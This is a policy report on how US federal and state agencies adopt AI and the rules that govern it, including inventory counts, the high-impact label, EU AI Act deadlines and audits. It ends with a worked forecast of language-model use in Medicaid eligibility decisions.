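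Adoption is also concentrated. Five large agencies account for more than half of the entries, while the 11 small agencies that took part reported 60 uses between them. Most entries give no details about how the tool was built. Among those that do, contractors had a part in 72 percent of the deployed tools but only about half of those still in development. Brookings leaves open whether agencies find it easier to finish purchased tools than homemade ones or have recently begun to build more themselves.

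### How reporting rules distort the trend

Federal agencies reported three times as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, but much of the increase came from agencies that had reported few uses before. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers 11 agencies whose combined total nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. Subtracting these from the government totals shows that all other agencies went from 139 uses to 1,023. The Justice Department went from about 15 to 241, according to its *AI Inventory*. Most of that increase probably reflects better record-keeping, since the department's staff are unlikely to have taken up more than 200 uses in one year.

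The 2025 figures have a similar flaw. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman said its actual use had not changed much. The agency had begun to include research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Energy Department's total rose from 79 to 340. GAO had found that both agencies' totals fell in 2024 because new guidance clarified what counted as research, so at least part of their 2025 rise probably reversed that fall.

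Agencies can also drop off the list. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) reported 137 uses in 2024, and the government closed it in 2025. Removing these agencies from both years changes the growth rate considerably.

| Agencies included | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| All except NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| All except NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |
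| All except NASA, Energy and USAID | 1,899 | 2,846 | 50% |

For forecasting, 40 to 50 percent is the better estimate of the list's growth in 2025, though some of that may reflect better reporting by the remaining agencies. Government Executive's headline increase of 105 percent is too high partly because it compares the final 2025 total with 1,757, an early 2024 count that OMB later raised to 2,133 as more agencies sent in their lists.

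Other rules lower the total. The 2025 guidance allows agencies to report twenty common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, writing computer code, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency that gives a drafting tool to every office can report it once. Agencies also differ in what they count as a use. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. Agencies do not have to report how many employees use a tool or how many cases it handles, so a model that scores a million claims counts the same as one that scores fifty.

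### The high-impact label

The share of AI uses classified as higher-risk fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent after the Trump administration changed the test for that category. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. The new rules cover AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with such an effect.

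Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those in the old category, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, one of which was the FBI's threat triage. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label.

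Agencies don't apply the high-impact test consistently. At the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked tools as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on tools whose output was not the sole basis for action. Across the government, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not. Counting them as high-impact would raise the high-impact share to 15.4 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, and rated two of them high-impact.

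The principal-basis test is a poor fit for ranking models. A parole board that reads a score along with the rest of the file could say that the score was not the principal basis for its decision. Yet Virginia's sentencing recommendation was optional and still lowered defendants' chance of going to prison or jail. In federal hiring, the government's personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The number of high-impact uses is therefore a lower limit on the number of tools that can affect what happens to a person.

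### Chatbots on officials' desks

GAO's study gives the cleanest count of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The 11 agencies reported 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, a rise from 6 to 25 percent of all their AI uses. GAO checked its classification with the agencies, although Veterans Affairs did not reply in time. About 61 percent of the 282 uses supported internal work, such as writing and finding information, 15 percent were for government services, and 9 percent were for health. But 159 were still ideas or projects in development, so at most 44 percent could have been in use.

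Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. There are 24 large agencies, so at least 19 had done so. If access counts as adoption, most large federal agencies had adopted chatbots within about three years of ChatGPT's release, whereas mortgage credit scores took 37 years to reach majority use.

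However, access is a weak measure of how much people use AI. When the Australian government tried Microsoft's Copilot in about sixty agencies in 2024, its evaluators found that only about a third of participants used it every day. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot late that year and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. These were their own estimates, and people who enjoy a new tool may well overstate the time it saves.

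Surveys that ask employees directly avoid part of this problem, but they go out of date quickly. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, published one in January 2024, *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*. Of 938 people working in British schools, health care, social work and emergency services, 22 percent were using generative AI and 45 percent knew of its use in their area of work. The answers are from 2023, so they are a minimum for today's use.

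Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) surveyed organisations instead. In autumn 2023, 37 percent of the 87 government bodies that replied had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70 percent were planning or testing uses. The two British surveys suggest that staff were initially ahead of their institutions, since many employees were already using chatbots when most government bodies had not deployed any AI.

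Agencies can also lose a tool they have adopted. In the 2025 lists, 102 uses relied on a version of Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software, according to Government Executive.

The table sets out what each figure can support.

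| Figure | Kind of adoption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3,611 federal uses, 2025 | All three kinds, including plans | Leaves out defence and much everyday chatbot use |
| 1,040 deployed federal uses, 2025 | All three kinds | Number of staff or cases |
| 445 high-impact uses, 2025 | Ranking models, mixed with clinical and telephone tools | Leaves out many advisory tools |
| 282 generative AI uses in 11 agencies, 2024 | Mainly chatbots and drafting tools | More than half not yet built |
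| More than three-quarters of large agencies, 2025 | Chatbots | Access, not use |
| 22 percent of British public service workers, 2023 | Chatbots | Out of date |
| 37 percent of British government bodies, 2023 | Any kind | Counts a body with one use the same as one with fifty |

None of these figures includes a separate count of agents. The closest official evidence is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Defense Department. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO's examples included agents, but there is no separate total for them.

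### Rules now in force

The main American rules are in two OMB memoranda of April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), by OMB director Vought (2025), covers use. It replaced a Biden memorandum of March 2024, issued 16 months after ChatGPT's release, and kept much of its structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and a yearly inventory.

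Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses of AI. They must test each tool before deploying it, assess its effects, monitor it for harm, train the people who operate it, build in a fail-safe and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot do this must stop using the tool. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

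The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, and it creates no rights for the public. Someone denied a benefit cannot sue on the grounds that the agency skipped the test. A later president can also replace a memorandum without Congress, as happened in 2025. The Computer Matching Act of 1988 went further by putting its safeguards into law.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, and meet the same safeguards for high-impact uses. A monitoring clause could have helped Wisconsin test the COMPAS score.

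The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds public bodies directly. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, including using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. Tools that support a human assessment based on facts about an actual crime remain legal. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including deciding who may receive public benefits, estimating a person's risk of reoffending and scoring creditworthiness, so this category covers several of the methods in this history.

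A public body must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, assign trained people to oversee it, tell people that it is being used on them, and register the use in an EU database. The register should eventually provide a count of high-risk public uses under one definition, which Europe now lacks. Uses in policing and migration will be listed in a section closed to the public.

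These duties were due to begin in August 2026. On 7 May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this group, subject to formal adoption, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026). The delay was meant to let officials finish guidance and technical standards first. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance. A Dutch agency could therefore keep using an existing model for several years before the full duties apply.

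In 2023 Connecticut passed one of the first American state laws on government agencies' use of AI. It required a yearly inventory of the AI systems the state's agencies use, beginning that December, and from February 2024 an agency had to assess a system's impact before putting it into use. The state must also keep checking that no system discriminates unlawfully. Unlike Congress with the tax formula, Connecticut ordered a check on outcomes within months of its first inventory. As PATTERN showed, carrying out such an order also takes data and staff.

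### What auditors say about compliance

In December 2023, GAO reported that five agencies had given complete information in their early inventories and 15 had gaps or errors. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies as a result. By September 2025, agencies faced 94 requirements related to AI in laws, presidential orders and guidance, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025).

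The safeguards for high-impact uses are poorly documented. In OMB's 2025 file, 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established appeal process, 78 have one in progress, 34 are marked as not needing one, and 317 have a blank entry. The count of 16 overstates the problem, because OMB asks for these details only once a use is fully deployed, and many of the 445 were not. Brookings counted only deployed uses and still found that more than 85 percent lacked some required information. A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped the work, but it leaves outsiders no way to check.

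For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 2026 deadline. Veterans Affairs said it had complied, and it filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.

Others met the deadline partly by changing labels. The Energy Department removed two versions of Copilot at one laboratory from the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. Some of these changes were sensible, since a general office assistant hardly ever decides anyone's rights. But the rules let an agency choose the label that determines whether it has to comply, without requiring outside approval.

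The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had not posted updates when FedScoop wrote. Together they accounted for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent. One of Homeland Security's is Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph a person and check the face against a database. GAO checked whether the department's inventory was complete and found in February 2026 that it contained the required information. The entries nevertheless give few details about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

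The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses in 2025. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general called for better classification of such uses in September 2026, about 17 months after M-25-21 introduced the high-impact label. The inspector general also called for a governance board and a strategy for generative AI.

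GAO also reported in March 2026 that OMB's guidance did not fully address known privacy risks. In a separate review of 13 purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that all four require staff to systematically collect and share lessons from their purchases, and the agencies agreed. Agencies buy most of their working AI from outside, so they have good reason to share lessons from failures such as the census handhelds.

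Auditors and agencies are both short of staff. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In October an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If other agencies reach the same view, they may give AI agents authority over cases to save labour, without first deciding that the agents are good enough.

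## Making the forecast for AI, with a worked example

Inventories show how many AI tools agencies report today. A forecast also needs a rate of spread and a way to check later whether it was right. The forecaster can estimate the rate from how older statistical methods spread, but has to choose which of them a given use of AI resembles, and that choice can move the predicted date by decades.

The work takes seven steps:

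1. Write a question that someone can settle. It should name the tool, the decision, the agencies and the source that will give the answer.
2. Name the kind of adoption. A chatbot for staff, a model that recommends decisions and an agent that makes them will spread at different speeds, and first routine use can come decades before majority use.
3. Choose the reference class, the past cases from which to take a base rate. A good match has a similar number of bodies that must decide, errors that show about as quickly, and officials with about as much discretion to lose.
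4. Take the rate from those cases. For a single agency this is a lag in years, and for many agencies it is a yearly rate of spread.
5. Adjust the rate for the ways in which AI differs, and write down the reason for each change.
6. Give a range of dates with probabilities, including the probability that it never happens.
7. List early signs that would change the forecast, and say when each should be visible.

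In Step 1, a question that is easy to settle may not be the most useful one. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that forecasters tend to define milestones by narrow skills because they need questions with clear answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040, but the answer will reveal little about whether AI can replace a professional. In government, it is worth asking both whether an agency has bought a tool, which is easy to answer, and whether staff decide cases with it, which is more useful to know.

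### Why AI might spread faster than the older methods

A parole board could use Burgess's table only if someone built it and kept it up to date, but AI can arrive as a new feature of software that an agency already rents. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, which states run under federal rules, is the best current example. From 1 January 2027, 43 states (counting the District of Columbia) must check that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these states plan to rely on their existing contractors, most often Deloitte. If a contractor adds a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to the eligibility system it already runs, the state may not need to invite new bids.

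Staff can also start using AI without waiting for a board to vote. A caseworker can ask a chatbot to draft a letter, and British public servants were already doing such things when most government bodies had not deployed any AI. This means a tool is first used earlier, but not that an agency makes it part of its routine any sooner.

One language model can do many jobs. Government Executive (2026) describes tools that the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are building for staff who handle SNAP, the federal food benefit. The tools are meant to answer policy questions, review eligibility documents and draft messages to recipients. An agency can also start using a language model without a record of past outcomes like the one the IRS spent years collecting through random audits, but it then has no such record to test the model against.

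Finally, states are under pressure to process more paperwork and make fewer errors. About 20 million people face the new Medicaid rules, and states must renew their coverage every six months. Officials in focus groups guessed that computer matching could settle 60 to 80 percent of cases. If that held for the whole group, four to eight million people would have to send in documents twice a year. SNAP errors will also start to cost states money in fiscal 2028, when a state whose error rate is at least 6 but under 8 percent must pay 5 percent of the benefits, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). Agencies adopted the older methods fastest where errors showed quickly, and SNAP agencies will both see their errors and pay for them.

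### Why high-stakes uses might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and institutions adapt more slowly than models improve. For an earlier paper, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what a person will do and make a decision based on the prediction, such as scoring criminal risk or the risk of child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression with a few hand-picked factors. Few were random forests like Pennsylvania's parole tool, and none used the technology behind language models.

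Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason AI spreads slowly, because a complex model is harder to test before use. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help find patients nobody has diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will generally keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

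Governments' duty to give reasons for their decisions also slows adoption. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled Medicaid recipients received, and it cut the hours of thousands of people. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the staff could explain how it worked. A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, but that reason may not describe how the model reached it, so a state could still lose in court.

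Purchasing obstacles hold back new firms more than AI itself, which states can still get through their existing contractors. Officials told Tolbert and colleagues that many firms had offered them new products for the work rules, but that buying from a new supplier takes too long, and they worried that untested products would not work as described. According to KFF's *Challenges with Implementing Work Requirements*, some states were also in the middle of multi-year computer projects.

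Officials' discretion matters less in Medicaid than it did in parole, because a caseworker who compares a pay slip with an income limit has little judgement to defend. The exemption for people who are "medically frail" requires more judgement, since someone must decide whether a condition is serious enough. In early 2026, 33 of the 43 states had not settled which definition to use. The census machine and the tax formula are therefore better precedents for the income check, while parole is a closer precedent for the medical exemption.

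### The record of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| What people forecast | Expected | What happened |
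|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment (most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

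The forecasts missed by less on how much people use AI than on what AI can do. The FrontierMath result was nearly three times the forecast, while the share of work tasks was about 1.4 times. A forecaster who takes Todd seriously should therefore move a capability date much earlier and an adoption date only somewhat earlier. One-year forecasts also did better than Todd's overall verdict suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

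Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the whole table. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that impacts would come slowly even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough should not count against their view. They also dispute the evidence for fast adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* says AI has spread faster than most technologies in history and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ChatGPT is usually compared with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and that it apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. They care about how long people use a tool and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day.

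A survey by the American Medical Association allows a direct comparison with parole. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. In log-odds, the measure used for the parole curve, that is a rise of 0.10, slower than parole's 0.14 a year. The figure is a warning that high-stakes use may grow slowly, but the models have improved greatly since then, so it is not an estimate for 2026.

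The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their list of 50 uses consists of tools that predict behaviour. A model that reads a pay slip and applies a published limit does clerical work with a right answer, and caution about predicting crime does not obviously apply to it. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They want high-stakes uses to spread slowly, but a government under pressure to save labour may adopt them faster. They concede that they could be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Even the blogger oliviahelens, who thinks they understate AI's impact, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they make good points about slow spread in safety-critical work. On this evidence, a forecast for benefit decisions should assume that AI will spread faster than statistical methods did in parole but much more slowly than chatbots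 have.

### When half the states will use a language model in Medicaid decisions

This example forecasts the year in which at least half of US states will routinely use a language model to draft or recommend decisions on whether a person qualifies for Medicaid. KFF, a health policy research organisation, and Georgetown University survey state officials about Medicaid every year, so their survey could provide both the starting count and the answer. The survey counts the District of Columbia as a state, and 50 states responded for January 2026, so half is 25.

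A state counts if caseworkers use a model on ordinary cases to propose approving, refusing or ending coverage, to propose an exemption, or to draft the decision letter with its reasons. It counts even if a person makes the final decision. Pilots do not count, nor do public chatbots or tools that only look up policy or copy figures from documents.

New Mexico shows why the wording matters. In Source New Mexico's *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*, Paula Morgan, chief information officer of the state's Medicaid agency, says that "AI is not making decisions" and that caseworkers are. The state nevertheless plans to use AI to help identify people exempt from the work rules. New Mexico counts if a language model marks someone as exempt and a caseworker confirms it, but not if the software only reads a timesheet.

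*Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies as States Prepare* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current count of states using AI in Medicaid. In January 2026, 22 states did, 15 of them in eligibility and enrolment.

| Use of AI in eligibility and enrolment | States |
|---|---|
| Any use | 15 |
| Finding policy information for staff | 7 |
| Extracting facts from uploaded documents | 5 |
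| Transcribing case notes and hearings | 2 |
| Bots that enrol newborns or collect contact details | 2 |
| Improving data matching | 1 |
| Drafting or recommending decisions | No such category |

We have no count of the states where AI recommends decisions, and the logistic curve cannot start from zero because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Two states is a reasonable assumption for January 2026. It gives log-odds of −3.18, the same as for parole prediction in 1975. One state would be a cautious starting value. Starting from five would treat every state that uses AI to extract facts from documents as if its software also recommended decisions, and starting from 15 would count every state that uses AI at all.

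The rate is the harder choice. The slow candidate is parole's 0.14 a year, from the rise between 1975 and 2004. For AI, Becker's Payer Issues' *How Medicaid redeterminations reshaped states’ policies* gives the counts for January 2025, when 50 states had also responded:

- Five states used AI in eligibility and enrolment in 2025. The odds were 5 to 45, and the log-odds were −2.20.
- Fifteen states did in 2026. The odds were 15 to 35, and the log-odds were −0.85.
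- The log-odds rose by 1.35 in one year, almost ten times the parole rate.
- AI for helping the public went from 12 states to 14, a rise of 0.21.

The fast rate is based on ten states and one year. If five more states had already used AI in January 2025 without reporting it, the rate would fall from 1.35 to 0.54. The fast rate also measures how AI use spread for easier tasks, such as policy look-up. A middle rate of 0.43 is about three times the parole rate and a third of the fast one. The number of years to reach half the states is the starting log-odds, without the minus sign, divided by the rate. Starting from two states, the parole rate gives 3.18 ÷ 0.14, or 22.7 years.

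| States in January 2026 | Parole rate, 0.14 | Public-help rate, 0.21 | Middle rate, 0.43 | Fast rate, 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2053 | 2044 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 2 | 2048 | 2041 | 2033 | 2028 |
| 5 | 2041 | 2036 | 2031 | 2027 |
| 15 (any AI use) | 2032 | 2030 | 2027 | 2026 |

The forecast depends on how the rates in the table are weighted. Starting from two states, one might give the parole rate 30 percent, the middle rate 50 percent and the fast rate 20 percent. The middle rate deserves the most weight because states face a deadline and already have contractors, while parole boards had neither. The fast rate deserves less because it comes from a year of growth in policy look-up tools, and states have to answer for the results of tools they use in decisions. Multiplying every probability by 0.85 then allows for a 15 percent chance that courts, legislators or failures keep the tool below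 half the states. This gives a 17 percent chance that half the states will have adopted by the end of 2028, 60 percent by the end of 2033 and 85 percent by the end of 2048, with a median of 2033.

The weights are judgements. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the middle rate to the fast one doubles the chance for 2028 to 34 percent, but leaves the chance for 2033 at 60 percent.

The next annual survey should give the first sign of which rate AI is following. If the number of states using any AI in eligibility and enrolment grows at the parole rate, it will be 16 or 17 in January 2027. At the middle rate it will be 20, and at the fast rate 31. The number using AI to draft or recommend decisions would be about three in January 2028 at the parole rate, between four and five at the middle rate, and 19 at the fast rate. A count of four that year would rule out the fast rate but would not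 distinguish between the other two.

Some reasons to revise the forecast would be visible without a survey. A contractor making drafted decisions a standard feature for all its states would justify a higher rate, as would a deadline for the method itself, such as a federal order to use it. A sudden drop in the number of people found eligible could bring lawsuits and slow the spread. Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, advises states to watch for such a drop.

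### The first binding oversight of that use

This forecast estimates when the first binding rule, court ruling or official audit will deal specifically with language models in Medicaid eligibility decisions. General laws do not count. Connecticut's 2023 law already requires state agencies to assess their AI systems, so counting it would mean that oversight arrived before the tool. Guidance does not count either, and it can also be slow. The US Agriculture Department issued its first guidance on automation in SNAP in early 2024 but had published nothing specific to AI by that September, according to APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024).

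The median lag for checks on procedure in the older cases was seven years, so counting from 2026 gives 2033. But most of those lags are for a single agency, while this tool may soon be in use in several states, and the forecast is only for the first check in any of them. If one agency has an even chance of a check within seven years, and its chance is the same every year, then an even chance of a first check takes seven state-years of use in total, such as one year in seven states.

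The middle curve gives two states in 2026, three in 2027 and between four and five in 2028, so the running total passes seven in mid-2028. It passes seven around the start of 2029 at the parole rate and in the autumn of 2027 at the fast rate. The speed of adoption therefore affects the date of the first check far less than it affects the date of majority use.

The calculation assumes that states are independent and equally likely to face a lawsuit or an audit. But several share a contractor, so one flaw may appear in all of them at once, and a ruling in one state helps lawyers in the next. Challenges may come sooner because states must give at least 10 days' notice before ending someone's Medicaid, which gives people a decision to contest, as Arkansas found. They may come later because many states pay private insurers to run Medicaid, and KFF's *A View of Medicaid Today and a Look Ahead*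 reports that by July 2025 fewer than a quarter of these states required insurers to disclose AI used in approving treatment. Long delays have happened before, as when Illinois used parole tables for over forty years without any known check. A fair forecast is 2028, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to 2035, and a court or an auditor is more likely than Congress to act first.

A published comparison of the tool's decisions by race will probably take longer. The median of the four older lags is about 35 years, which would put the comparison in about 2061. A law ordering it, like the one behind PATTERN's two-year review, would bring that date forward more than any change in the technology.

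### How such a forecast goes wrong

The most common error is to count pilots and plans as adoption. In May and June 2026, APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* asked state SNAP agencies about their methods, and 39 answered. Of these, 82 percent were "implementing or considering" AI or automation to reduce errors, but only 41 percent were using tools that flag risky cases for review. In answer to another question, 55 percent said they were using predictive analytics to identify such cases. Whether more than half of agencies appear to have adopted these methods therefore depends on which figure a forecaster uses. If the 11 states that did not answer have no tools for flagging risky cases, the 41 percent becomes 32 percent. None of these figures measures the use of language models.

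Pilots can also be mistaken for a trend toward routine use. In 2026 Code for America published its second yearly assessment of AI in state governments. According to BriefGlance's *US States Embrace AI, But Report Warns of Long Road*, many states had moved from preparing for AI to piloting it, but far fewer had gone further. A curve fitted to the pilots would predict widespread routine use, although nobody yet knows what share of pilots become routine.

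A change in definition can look like growth in adoption. Six states told KFF about current or planned use of AI for the new work rules. Tolbert and colleagues wrote that the six "intend to use" it, KFF announced that they "are using" it, and Source New Mexico reported that they had already begun, though it listed Kansas where KFF lists California. Someone who used the first wording for one year and the second for the next would record a rise from zero to six even if nothing had changed in the states.

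Forecasters also forget that agencies give tools up. Suppose states adopt by copying at rate r, and a share q of the users drop the tool each year:

yearly growth in p = r × p × (1 − p) − q × p

The share p then levels off at 1 − q/r instead of at 100 percent. If r is 0.14 and q, the share of users who drop out each year, is 0.07, p levels off at half. At the middle rate, with 5 percent dropping out each year, p would level off at 88 percent and reach half late in 2034, more than a year later than without dropouts. No survey has yet covered whether states have stopped using a model, so nobody can estimate q for Medicaid.

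The last error is to pick the precedent that suits the conclusion. A company selling eligibility software can start from 15 states at the fast rate and conclude that half the country adopted in 2026. A sceptic can start from one state at the parole rate and put the date in 2053. Both would be using real numbers. In this example, the date depends more on the rate than on the starting number of states. Starting from five states instead of one moves the middle date by four years, while switching from the parole rate to the fast rate, starting from two states, moves it by twenty. A forecaster should therefore spend most of the available time on the reference class, and should show the whole table to anyone who has to act on the date.
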